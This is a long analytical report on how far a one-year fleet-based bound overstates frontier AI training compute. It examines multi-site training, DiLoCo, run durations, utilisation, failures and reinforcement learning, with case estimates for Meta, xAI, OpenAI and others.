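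For Anthropic, limiting a run to one chip type and limiting it to one site exclude largely the same chips. The Indiana and Mississippi campuses probably have the same kind of chip, so if Anthropic could link them, it would have matching chips worth about 670,000 H100e for a single run. Linking more sites would add little unless it could also mix chip types.

### Linking data centres

Developers can extend a run across sites by giving each site a full copy of the model and a share of the batch, as in ordinary data parallelism. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this distributed training if a central organisation coordinates the sites. "Decentralised" would then apply to runs by several independent parties, though Epoch AI uses it for both kinds of run.

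Google trained the first Gemini model across several data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, but it isn't clear how many there were or how far apart. For Gemini 2.5, Google split the batch across several nearby buildings. Epoch AI estimates that this run used 2 to 20 pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, or about 18,000 to 180,000 chips. Epoch derived this range from a guess at the model's training compute, so it isn't independent evidence of the run's size. At the chips' peak 8-bit performance, the range is 8,000 to 83,000 H100e.

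In a test over a much longer distance, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. AIgazine reports that the two sites achieved over 96% of the speed of a single-site run. The loss is small, but coordinating twenty sites would be much harder.

Epoch AI worked through a hypothetical run on 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, to see how far multi-site training could go. The sites would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, or 9 million H100e. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, they could do about 5×10^28 FLOP. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, use 4 trillion of them for each token, and be trained on 2,000 trillion tokens.

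The sites have to exchange gradients after every batch, so the cost depends on how long a batch takes. Epoch AI's calculation goes as follows:

- Extrapolating from published experiments gives a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens.
- The run then has about 1.8 million steps, or one every 4.8 seconds.
- A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of fibre.
- At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 million gigabits, which takes 190 milliseconds over a link of 6 million gigabits a second.

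The exchange takes about 220 milliseconds in total, less than 5% of the time for each batch. A link that fast would have about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI nonetheless estimates that the network would cost $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

This result depends heavily on the batch size. With batches of 63 million tokens, like DeepSeek v3's, the same run would need about 32 million steps, each taking 270 milliseconds. A 220-millisecond exchange at each step would lengthen the run by about 80% unless the chips could keep calculating during it. Distance matters much less, because the signal's travel time is only about a tenth of the exchange.

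Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business Azure, is more cautious about distance and thinks linked data centres would have to be relatively close together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed*. Still, Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. That is over 20 times Epoch AI's estimated cost for the hypothetical network, though the deals may cover many links unrelated to training.

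Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get enough power, because using several sites adds network links that can fail, makes the engineering harder, and requires more permits. A single campus would also suit any future training method that needs more communication. A developer that keeps a run on one site may therefore be choosing the simpler option, so a checker can infer little from that choice about whether it could have used more.

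### Synchronising less often

Methods that exchange data only occasionally can work with much slower links. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for many steps. The sites then calculate the average change in the parameters,

Δ = average over all sites of (parameters at the start − parameters at the end),

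and use it in place of a gradient to update the shared model. The update also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site then continues from the new version. In the original experiments, sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, cutting the traffic 500-fold.

Training becomes less efficient as sites are added because their copies of the model drift apart. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. With that penalty, a developer that joined eight equal sites would have eight times the chips of one site but only about 5.3 times the effective compute. A simple extrapolation gives a penalty factor of 6 for 10,000 sites. This loss reduces what the developer gains from the run, but it doesn't affect a fleet-based bound, which counts operations.

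Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version, also lets sites train without waiting for each other, so a failure stops only the site where it happens. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for others if there is time to spare, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more tokens. The system exchanges the model in 24 fragments, one at each step, to keep traffic steady. In a simulation by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, a cluster of 1.2 million chips divided into eight groups spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for an undivided cluster. In the announcement, Douillard compares the 88% with 27%, but the 27% is for a cluster that can't continue without its failed chips.

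Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage if the conventional run used the same slow links, since a developer planning to use conventional synchronisation would build faster ones.

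In these tests, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% over several benchmarks, close to the 64.4% for conventionally trained models. A rough estimate suggests that a 1.5-fold loss of compute would have produced a larger gap. In the paper's experiments, going from a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 128 billion tokens to a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens took about 20 times the compute and raised the average text score by about 10 points. At that rate, losing a factor of 1.5 would lower the score by about 1.4 points. The newer method therefore probably loses less compute than the older experiments suggested, although differences of half a point between runs seem to be mostly noise.

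The main reason for doubt is that the real experiments were small. They used thousands of chips, and the millions existed only in simulation. Training the 5-billion-parameter model took about 3×10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 as much as Grok 4. Projects that train over the ordinary internet have used similar methods at about the same scale. One of the largest, the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1, took about 6×10^22 FLOP. Its computers spent 7 minutes synchronising after every 38 minutes of training, so they lost about 16% of their time. Epoch AI thinks such projects could technically reach the scale of leading models but are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. Large developers already have enough chips, and their links are much faster.

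Google tested whether a training run could use extra chips that were available only some of the time, as might happen at night when fewer people use its products. With four times the usual number of chips available for half of the work, training with Decoupled DiLoCo took 62% of the normal time, which is almost exactly the best possible. Conventional training took 80%. When only a quarter more chips were available, conventional training took longer than it did with no extra chips, because reorganising the run took more time than the extra chips saved. The model had just 2 billion parameters. If the result holds for large models, even pre-training could use some of the chips that serve users at busier times.

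The other experiment combined two generations of TPU in one run. The slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation. When all the groups had to wait for each other, the cluster spent 84% of its time on useful work. When they didn't have to wait, it spent 100%, and the model scored about the same (55.3% rather than 54.4% on text, and 37.0% rather than 37.6% on images). This experiment relied on a single manufacturer's hardware and software, so combining TPUs with Nvidia or Trainium chips would be much harder.

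### Scattering reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training because the chips generating attempts at a task don't need to exchange gradients. They need a copy of the model and regular parameter updates, and they send back text, which takes little bandwidth. Many developers also let these chips use a version of the model that is typically two to five steps old, so they can keep working while they wait for the next version.

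The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, the largest reinforcement-learning run of its kind as of December 2025. More than 800 nodes, each a separate computer or group of computers, contributed attempts over the internet to train a model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, the chips that generated attempts used four times as much compute as the chips that updated the model. About 80% of the compute therefore came from chips that did not need to be near each other. That share was so high partly because Prime Intellect discarded groups of attempts that gave no useful signal.

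A large developer could do the same across its own data centres. If Anthropic had divided its 1.19 million H100e in this ratio at the end of 2025, about 240,000 would have updated the model and 950,000 would have generated attempts. The first group would have fitted easily into the Indiana campus. The others could have been at any site, and the mix of chip types would have mattered less, since chips don't need to be synchronised to generate attempts.

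How much this loosens the site limit depends on the share of reinforcement learning in the run. Suppose Anthropic had split the compute of a 90-day run equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning, with the same utilisation in both. It could have done the pre-training at its Indiana campus in about 65 days and the reinforcement learning on its whole fleet in the other 25. The run would have used about 1.4 times as much compute as the Indiana campus alone could have supplied in that time. The real gain would be smaller, because chips generating attempts usually reach much lower utilisation than chips doing pre-training.

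## How long does a training run last, and how efficiently does it run?

The largest training runs with published durations took about three months, so a bound that covers a full year is about four times too high from duration alone. Utilisation makes the bound too high by a further factor of roughly 2 to 8, because the chips in runs with usable figures did useful arithmetic at between an eighth and a half of their peak speed.

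### How long do runs last?

Epoch AI has collected training times for well over a hundred models. The table gives the times for some large language models and the factor T/t that each time contributes to a one-year bound.

| Model | Published | Training time (days) | One year ÷ training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 | 24 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 | 3.8 |
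| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 89 | 4.1 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 | 4.1 |

Estimates of how fast training time is growing depend on which models they cover. Epoch AI finds that it grew 1.2-fold a year across all notable models since 2010, excluding fine-tuned versions of other models. For leading models since 2018, it finds growth of 1.53-fold a year, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 1.37 to 1.71. For language models that were among the five largest when released, it finds growth of 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The two rates for leading models agree within their uncertainty. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and more chips and faster chips account for the rest.

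Much of this growth seems to have come before 2023. GPT-4 took 95 days to train. If durations had kept growing 1.4-fold a year, a run of the same standing in early 2025 would have taken about 180 days. Grok 3 took 90 days, although it used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 may have taken longer, since Epoch AI estimates it took 90 to 165 days, but developers have published few durations for their largest recent runs. Assuming three to five months is safer than extrapolating the trend.

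Durations are also hard to compare because training now has more stages. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes how the AI company Reflection trained its first open-weight model on Nvidia's GB300 chips. Pre-training took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips. Two rounds of mid-training took about four more days, and the main reinforcement-learning run took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips. Training therefore took at least 54 days, not counting fine-tuning and some other stages. For a one-year bound, pre-training alone would give a T/t of 17, but the true figure is at most 7.

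### Why don't developers train for longer?

A developer can get more compute out of the same chips by running them for longer. But *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argues that very long runs are overtaken by competitors who start later with better chips, more money and better algorithms.

In its simplest form, the argument assumes that a developer has to finish by a fixed date and can use only the chips it has when it starts. Let the compute available to it grow at a continuous rate g per year. If it starts d years before the deadline, its fleet is only e^(−gd) times as large as it will be at the deadline. The compute of the run is then proportional to

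d × e^(−gd).

The derivative is (1 − gd) × e^(−gd), which is zero at d = 1/g, the best run length. A shorter run uses more chips but for too little time, while a longer run commits the developer to too small a fleet. If available compute triples every year, g is ln 3 (about 1.10) and the best length is 0.91 years, or about 11 months. If it quadruples every year, the best length is just under nine months.

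| Length of run, with threefold yearly growth | Compute, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% |
| 6 months | 86% |
| 11 months | 100% |
| 18 months | 86% |
| 24 months | 66% |

The curve is quite flat near its peak. A developer that trains for six months gets 86% of the maximum and can use its chips for something else during the preceding five months.

Sevilla and colleagues measured compute per dollar rather than fleet size, and the best run length they found depended heavily on which trends they included. With only hardware improving, at the rate they estimated in 2022, the best length was 3.6 years. Adding better algorithms shortened it to 1.2 years, which is the basis for their headline claim that runs would last less than 14 to 15 months. Adding growing budgets as well shortened it to 6.5 months.

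Epoch AI later updated the inputs to yearly gains of 3-fold from algorithms and 1.35-fold from hardware prices, and left out budgets. The best length for a training run is then 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) years, or 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI expected training times to reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

No language model in Epoch AI's list took longer to train than the 6.5 months in the 2022 essay's shortest scenario. Falcon-180B came closest, at just under six months. OpenAI Five, a system that plays a video game, took 296 days in 2019, but it used far less compute than the language models in the table. The limits have held up, but this is weak support for the theory behind them, because the largest runs have mostly lasted about half as long as the shortest limit. If developers had been choosing durations to maximise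 compute, and their compute was growing threefold a year, a three-month run would have given them 43% less compute than they could have had.

Renting may explain part of the difference. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer renting a small share of the available chips has a reason to wait and then train briefly on a large number of them. They didn't study this case in depth, but it matters now because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity. A developer that owns its chips can also use them for other work after the run, so buying them shortly before the deadline is less wasteful than the formula implies. Sevilla and colleagues also expected uncertainty about future progress to make developers wary of long commitments.

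The assumption of a fixed set of chips is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose instead that a developer adds every new chip to the run as it arrives. The compute of the run is then proportional to

(1 − e^(−gd)) ÷ g,

which keeps rising with d, so no length is too long. With threefold growth, a year-long run of this kind does as much work as the deadline-day fleet could do in 0.61 years. The best run on a fixed set of chips manages only 0.33. But returns still diminish. Starting a year earlier, for a two-year run, adds only a third to the total, because the fleet was so small in that first year.

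Epoch AI thinks developers can add chips mid-run with some engineering effort, so it left growing budgets out of its update. During reinforcement learning, Reflection several times changed the number of chips updating its model without losing progress. Better algorithms are harder to add mid-run. In May 2026, Epoch AI added a case to the 2022 essay to cover this. The developer in that case keeps adding hardware but can't change its training method after the run starts, and the best run length is 10.2 months.

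In practice, engineers change some of the method during a run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes months-long runs in which staff keep adding new code, data and settings. Such changes caused 17% of the incidents recorded across 778,135 training jobs, most of which were presumably small.

A developer can also keep training a model after releasing it. Training then has no single finish date, and the total compute used to produce the latest version grows for as long as the developer builds on the same parameters. This total may exceed a one-year bound. To count all of it, T has to include the time since the original pre-training began.

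### What does utilisation count?

The usual measure is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU:

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP/s of all the chips.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the middle term as 6P + 12 × layers × width × sequence length, where P is the number of parameters and width is how many numbers represent a token inside the model. The 6P is the rule of thumb for training compute. The rest is for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the text. This addition matters mainly when texts are long.

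MFU counts only the arithmetic that the model requires, so a chip can be busy all the time and still have a low MFU if, for example, it repeats calculations. A chip needs the intermediate results of each prediction to work out how to correct the parameters. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and recompute them when needed. If they recompute everything, the chip does eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. Only six count, so MFU can't exceed 75% even on perfect hardware. Reflection avoided recomputation in pre-training but recomputed everything in reinforcement learning, where the texts were much longer.

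Time that chips spend waiting also lowers MFU. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts communication at 10% to 15% for one common method on just 64 chips, and idle time at 15% to 25% when a model is split into four pipeline stages. It recommends aiming for an MFU above 40%.

Efficiency varies widely in practice. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 55.2% for MegaScale, a ByteDance system that trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 chips. Reflection reached only 21% in steady pre-training. One likely reason is that its model, Beam, is sparse and uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, so the chips have to move a lot of data for relatively little arithmetic. Another likely reason is that the GB300 has a 16-bit peak of 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s, 2.3 times that of an H100, so it needs data sooner.

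Reflection's MFU figures for mid-training are lower still, at 13.7% with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with texts of up to 512,000. Part of this drop is probably due to Reflection's formula, which leaves out the arithmetic for attention. Attention was only about 2% of the arithmetic in pre-training, but its share grows with the length of the text, so 7.7% understates how much model arithmetic the chips were doing.

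Epoch AI found that utilisation rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year across the 22 leading models for which it had estimates. The 90% interval was 1.0 to 1.2, so there may have been no rise. Beam's figures are a reason not to extrapolate this trend, because sparse models and faster chips can easily cancel out several years of software improvements.

### How much time do failures cost?

MFU usually measures how much of the chips' peak compute a run uses while it is going. But T and t in the bound are calendar time, so u also has to account for the hours when the run is stopped.

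In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips work in step, so one faulty chip can halt thousands. Engineers or an automatic system must find the fault, replace the machine and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. The run loses any work done since that checkpoint. Saving more often reduces the loss but takes time. When Wan and colleagues had a standard tool save a checkpoint after every training step, speed fell to about 40% of normal. With their own method, which saves in the background, speed stayed at 99%.

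The best-known failure figures come from Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Hardware failures caused 78% of them. Meta still kept the run going more than 90% of the time, largely through automated recovery. Wan and colleagues cite a hardware failure every 2.78 hours for the same training. That rate is too high, because 78% of 419 interruptions is about one every four hours.

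The 54-day figure also conflicts with the 89 days in Epoch AI's list, and probably covers only the part of the run for which Meta counted interruptions. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 3.8×10^25 FLOP. If all the chips worked on it throughout, overall utilisation, including stoppages, was about 30% over 89 days or about 50% over 54 days.

By 2025, ByteDance was doing better. Wan and colleagues report that up to 97% of the time in a three-month job on 9,600 chips was productive. Their system keeps spare machines ready, and it removes a whole group of suspect machines at once instead of searching for the faulty one while thousands of chips sit idle. Some faults remain very hard to find because they cause no visible failure. In one case, a chip produced wrong results without any error message, and engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to identify it.

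Reflection's account from November 2026 is the most detailed. Its pre-training run made lasting progress 77% of the time, which means that it lost about five of the 21.9 days:

- For 1.7 days, Reflection used the cluster for other purposes.
- The run restarted 103 times. The median restart took 9.7 minutes, so at that rate the restarts took about 0.7 days in all.
- Slower restarts and work lost by going back to a checkpoint presumably account for most of the remaining 2.6 days.

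Most of the loss was avoidable. Reflection applied fixes when it relaunched the run for the last fifth of the training steps, and the productive share rose from 73% to 92%.

The chips were also slow after each restart. They typically took 34 minutes to reach 90% of their normal speed, and in 19 cases the run crashed again before fully recovering. This warm-up lowered the average MFU from 21% to 18%.

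Multiplying 18% by 77% gives an overall utilisation of about 14%. By the rule of thumb, training 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. At peak speed, 6,144 chips could have done 2.6×10^25 FLOP in 21.9 days, which gives a similar utilisation of about 13%. The factor 1/u is therefore between 7 and 8. An outsider who used the steady MFU of 21% would get a factor of less than 5. If the fleet is counted at its 8-bit peak, as in Epoch AI's H100-equivalents, the correct factor is about 15, because Reflection trained mostly in 16-bit arithmetic.

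Preparing for failures also takes chips away from the run. *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the others as spares. The 6,144 chips in the run therefore came from racks holding 6,912. The spares ran less important jobs in the meantime, but setting them aside still raises N/n by a factor of about 1.1.

Both companies' failure rates were well below the one failure per chip per year in Google's simulations of very large clusters. Meta had one interruption for every 5.8 years of chip time, and Reflection had one for every 3.3 years. Even at Meta's rate, a run on 1.2 million chips would stop every two and a half minutes. Reflection's restarts took four times that long, so a run this large would need a way to continue without its failed chips.

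### Why is reinforcement learning less efficient?

In reinforcement learning, most of the chips generate attempts at tasks, and like chips serving users, they are limited by memory. Reflection's run used between 3.9 and 5.4 inference chips for every chip that updated the model, so about four-fifths of the run's chips were generating attempts.

Agentic tasks add other delays. When a model writes a program and tests it, for example, it has to wait for the test to finish, and Reflection's inference chips, which generate the attempts, keep memory reserved until it does. These chips also stop generating each time they load new parameters. Reflection avoided some of the waiting by running the inference chips independently of the chips that update the model, but the updates can still only happen as fast as finished attempts arrive.

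Few developers publish utilisation for reinforcement learning, so outside estimates rely on assumptions. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are 10% and 3.2%, compared with 23% for pre-training. The appendix describes the simulation in more detail, so they may have used its range. At these midpoints, the factor 1/u is about 4 for pre-training and either 10 or 32 for reinforcement learning.

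A shift towards reinforcement learning therefore raises the overstatement factor in FLOP even if the run uses the same chips for the same time. The table shows the size of this effect for the invented company introduced at the start, which has 100,000 chips and a run of 43.2 million chip-hours. It assumes 40% utilisation for pre-training and uses both midpoints for reinforcement learning.

| Reinforcement learning's share of the run's chip-hours | Overstatement in FLOP, at 10% utilisation | Overstatement in FLOP, at 3.2% utilisation | Overstatement in chip-hours |
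|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 51 | 20 |
| 50% | 81 | 94 | 20 |
| 80% | 127 | 192 | 20 |

The last column stays the same because the run used 43.2 million of the fleet's 876 million chip-hours that year, regardless of how much the chips computed. Utilisation matters only when chip-hours are converted into FLOP, because the bound assumes every chip runs at its peak speed.

Beam shows that these shares are realistic. Its main reinforcement-learning run took about 7.1 million chip-hours and pre-training took 3.2 million, so reinforcement learning accounted for 69% of their combined chip-hours. If the reinforcement-learning run had 10% utilisation, it used about 5.7×10^24 FLOP, or 63% of the combined FLOP. At 3.2% utilisation, it used about 1.8×10^24 FLOP, or 35%. These figures are rough because Denain and Wu chose their ranges for older chips and other companies' models. But they mean that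 an outsider who knew exactly how many chips Reflection had used, and for how long, could still be wrong by a factor of three about the FLOP of the longest stage of training.

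## How far has the bound exceeded the compute of known models?

A bound covering one year of a developer's whole fleet has ranged from roughly 14 times (xAI) to 500 times (Meta) the compute of the largest runs with usable public figures. Most of the difference comes from the share of its chips each company used for the run, because run length and utilisation vary much less.

Each factor below is the fleet's peak compute over twelve months divided by the compute of the run. The fleet is the number of H100e the developer owned or had available around the time of the run. Each H100e counts as 3.1×10^22 FLOP, which is twelve months at the H100's dense 16-bit peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s. The fourth column splits the factor into N/n, T/t and 1/u.

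| Model | Fleet (H100e) | Compute of the run (FLOP) | Chips × time × utilisation | Overstatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 400,000 | 3.8×10^25 | 24 × 4.1 × 3.3 | 330 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | 829,000 | 5.2×10^25 | 26 × 7.6 × 2.5 | 500 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 203,000 | 3.1–4.6×10^26 | 2.0 × 4.1 × 1.7–2.5 | 14–21 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 234,000–337,000 | 5×10^26 | not known | 15–21 |
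| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 200,000 | 2.6×10^26 | 3.2 × 3.0 × 2.5 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,200–50,000 | 3.3×10^24 | 2.5–24 × 6.4 × 3.0 | 49–475 |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss public research) | 10,752 | 6.7×10^24 | 2.6 × 4.1 × 4.7 | 50 |

Time and utilisation together contribute a factor of 7 to 19 in every case where the overstatement can be split into separate factors. The factor from chips ranges from 2 to 26.

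Using the 8-bit peak would double every factor. That peak is the right ceiling for Behemoth and DeepSeek-V3, because their developers trained them largely in 8-bit arithmetic. It gives factors of about 1,000 for Behemoth and about 100 to 950 for DeepSeek-V3.

### Meta: from 829,000 chips to 32,000

Llama 3.1 405B has the best-documented training compute of any large commercial model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Six times their product is 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's stated figure.

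The size of Meta's fleet is less certain. Voronoi, a website for data graphics, reproduces an Epoch AI estimate that Meta had 400,000 H100e in mid-2024. Epoch AI derived its company figures from Nvidia's revenue and assumed that an H100 cost between $20,000 and $40,000, so uncertainty about the price alone could make the estimate wrong by a factor of two. The estimate covers chips that Nvidia had delivered, whether or not Meta had installed them.

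Only a small part of that fleet was in clusters meant for this kind of work. Meta (2024) described two clusters of 24,576 chips each, which supported Llama 3 and other AI research. The Llama 3.1 run used at most 16,384 chips in one of them. The chip ratio of 24 is therefore the product of three factors: about 8 for chips outside the two clusters, 2 for the other cluster, and 1.5 for chips in the same cluster that the run did not use.

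The report also resolves a conflict between two published durations, 54 and 89 days. It describes the 54 days as a "snapshot period" of pre-training, so they cover only part of the run. At the reported speed of 400 trillion operations a second per chip, the whole run would take 67 days on 16,384 chips. A duration of 89 days is plausible because part of the run used only 8,192 chips and there were stoppages.

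Behemoth was to be the largest model of Meta's next generation. Meta announced it in *The Llama 4 herd* on 5 April 2025, while it was still in training, but never released it. Its training run therefore falls outside the definition of a final training run used here, but it is the largest run Meta disclosed that year.

The model has nearly 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active for each token. The rule of thumb applies to the active ones, as *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, notes in its own estimates for sparse models. With 30 trillion tokens, the result is

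6 × 288×10^9 × 30×10^12 ≈ 5.2×10^25 FLOP.

Using all 2 trillion parameters would give seven times as much and lower the factor from 500 to about 70.

The token count is the least certain input. Meta wrote that "the overall data mixture" for Llama 4 held more than 30 trillion tokens, which may not be the number Behemoth processed. The hardware figures allow a rough check. Behemoth ran on 32,000 chips at 390 trillion operations per second each, so 5.2×10^25 FLOP would take 48 days, which is short for a flagship model. If the run lasted 90 days at the same speed, it used 9.7×10^25 FLOP, and the bound exceeds that by a factor of about 270.

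Most of the gap comes from the chips. The table covers Meta's fleet at the end of 2024, and its first three rows use Epoch AI's medians.

| Meta, end of 2024 | H100e | Reduction from the row above | Factor for Behemoth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | 829,000 | | 500 |
| Operating | 562,000 | 1.5 | 340 |
| Available for frontier AI | 248,000 | 2.3 | 150 |
| Largest training cluster | 100,000 | 2.5 | 60 |
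| Used in the run | 32,000 | 3.1 | 19 |

The chip ratio of 26 comes from more than one step. A checker who knew exactly which chips Meta's AI laboratory could use would still have a bound 150 times the compute of the run.

The drop from 562,000 to 248,000 is mostly due to recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. These are also large neural networks, some of which Meta trains on thousands of chips. They support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year, and Meta credits them with much of its growth in 2025. Meta therefore has good commercial reasons to give them a lot of compute, and an outsider can't assume that they use only a small part of the fleet.

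Meta has never disclosed how it splits its AI chips between its core business and generative AI. In early 2025, it said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than to generative AI. Less than half of its AI chips may have gone to the core business, however, because core spending also includes equipment that has nothing to do with AI. In an example from Epoch AI, AI takes 70% of capital spending and the core business takes 51%. The 30% that isn't for AI all belongs to the core business, which leaves 21% for recommendation systems, or only 30% of the spending on AI.

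Epoch AI estimates that frontier AI's share of the operating fleet in 2024 was between 25% and 80%, with a median of 45%. It bases the lower limit partly on the 100,000-chip cluster, which was already a substantial part of the fleet. The estimated frontier count therefore ranges from 124,000 to 480,000 H100e, and the factor calculated from it ranges from 75 to 290. Commentators put the recommendation systems' share at 50% to 60% in mid-2025, but Epoch AI describes these figures as offhand remarks on a podcast.

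The number of chips Meta owned is also uncertain. In 2024, Meta forecast that it would have computing power equal to nearly 600,000 H100s by the end of the year. Epoch AI's median estimate is higher, at 603,000 H100 equivalents in Nvidia chips and another 220,000 in AMD chips. If Meta's forecast was accurate and covered all its chips, the bound exceeds Behemoth's training compute by a factor of 360 rather than 500.

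Meta may also have bought fewer chips than it planned. According to Epoch AI, Meta intended to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) in 2024, but the research firm Omdia estimated that it bought 224,000. Subtracting the difference from Epoch AI's median lowers Meta's factor to about 430. None of these corrections brings Meta's factor close to xAI's.

It isn't clear why Behemoth used only a third of the largest cluster. Epoch AI doubts that Meta would have shared such a cluster with the recommendation teams, but can't rule it out. Other Llama 4 models and experiments could have used some of the remaining chips, and some chips may not have been fully installed yet.

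### xAI: a new fleet built around one site

Grok 3's factor is much lower because xAI used about half of its chips for the run. At the end of 2024, xAI had 203,000 H100e available, about 167,000 at Colossus and the rest rented or at smaller sites. *Compute-intensive models*, a list in Epoch AI's database, gives Grok 3's training compute as 4.64×10^26 FLOP, based on a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

xAI may have committed more than half of its compute to the run. The first 100,000 chips at Colossus began running in September 2024, and the second 100,000 arrived over the following months. When the run started, xAI probably had little more than 134,000 H100e in total, which would make the chip ratio about 1.3.

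xAI had no advertising business to supply and no cloud customers, since it did not rent out Colossus until 2026. It also had few users by the standards of OpenAI or Google. Epoch AI thinks its spending on inference in 2024 was probably below its spending on R&D. Having most chips on one campus helped as well, because a run could use a large part of the fleet without linking distant data centres. xAI was also the only major company devoted purely to AI that owned most of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. But ownership by itself doesn't make the bound tight, as Meta's case makes clear.

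The twelve-month rule overstates xAI's compute because it counts a full year of work from chips that were only months old. A rough count for 2024 includes four months for the first 100,000 chips, a full year for about 34,000 that were rented or at other sites, and an average of a few weeks for chips that arrived later. That comes to about 75,000 chip-years, or 2.3×10^27 FLOP, so the fleet could have performed only five to eight times Grok 3's training compute.

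Grok 4 came out in mid-2025, before any of Colossus 2 was running. Colossus had 200,000 Hopper chips by February of that year and later added 30,000 newer Blackwell chips, bringing it to 276,000 H100e. Other sites and rented chips add 34,000 to 61,000 H100e, so the fleet was between 234,000 H100e without the Blackwell chips and 337,000 with them. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used about 5×10^26 FLOP, so the bound is 15 to 21 times the run's compute, much the same as for Grok 3.

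The bound was this close only during a particular period in xAI's growth. At the end of 2025, the company had 635,000 H100e. A bound based on that fleet is 40 times the compute of Grok 4, so xAI would have had to train a model with more than twice Grok 4's compute to keep the factor below 20.

### GPT-4.5 and the problem of circular estimates

The factor for GPT-4.5 is based only on chip count and training time, because OpenAI has not published the model's parameter count or number of training tokens. Epoch AI gives no figure in FLOP, but the midpoints of its ranges for the run are about 63,000 H100s and 122 days. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, this gives 2.6×10^26 FLOP.

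The factor here depends heavily on when the fleet is counted. OpenAI had around 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 384,000 a year later. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, it had reached about 200,000 by the middle of 2024, when the run was probably under way, which gives a factor of 24. The year-end fleet would give 45, but the additional chips arrived mostly after the run. With the mid-year fleet, the factor is 11 for the largest and longest run within Epoch AI's ranges, and 51 for the smallest and shortest.

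These figures for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are useful summaries, but they don't test the formula. If an analyst doesn't know a run's compute and estimates it as n × p × t × u, dividing the bound by that estimate only gives back the chip, time and utilisation terms, with the analyst's guesses for n, t and u. An analyst who assumed 40% utilisation will get a factor that includes 2.5 for utilisation, whatever utilisation the chips actually achieved.

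Grok 3 shows how much can depend on such an assumption. At their 16-bit peak, 100,000 H100s could do 7.7×10^26 FLOP in the 90 days that Epoch AI lists for the run. The estimate of 4.64×10^26 FLOP for training compute would then require 60% utilisation, well above the 38% to 43% that Meta reached with Llama 3.1 on far fewer chips. The estimate may be based on 8-bit arithmetic, more chips or a longer run, or it may be too high. At 40% utilisation, the same chips would have done 3.1×10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The ratio of 17 between the compute of Grok 3 and GPT-4, cited above in the comparison of run lengths, implies 3.6×10^26 FLOP if GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25. Because these figures differ, the table gives a range for Grok 3.

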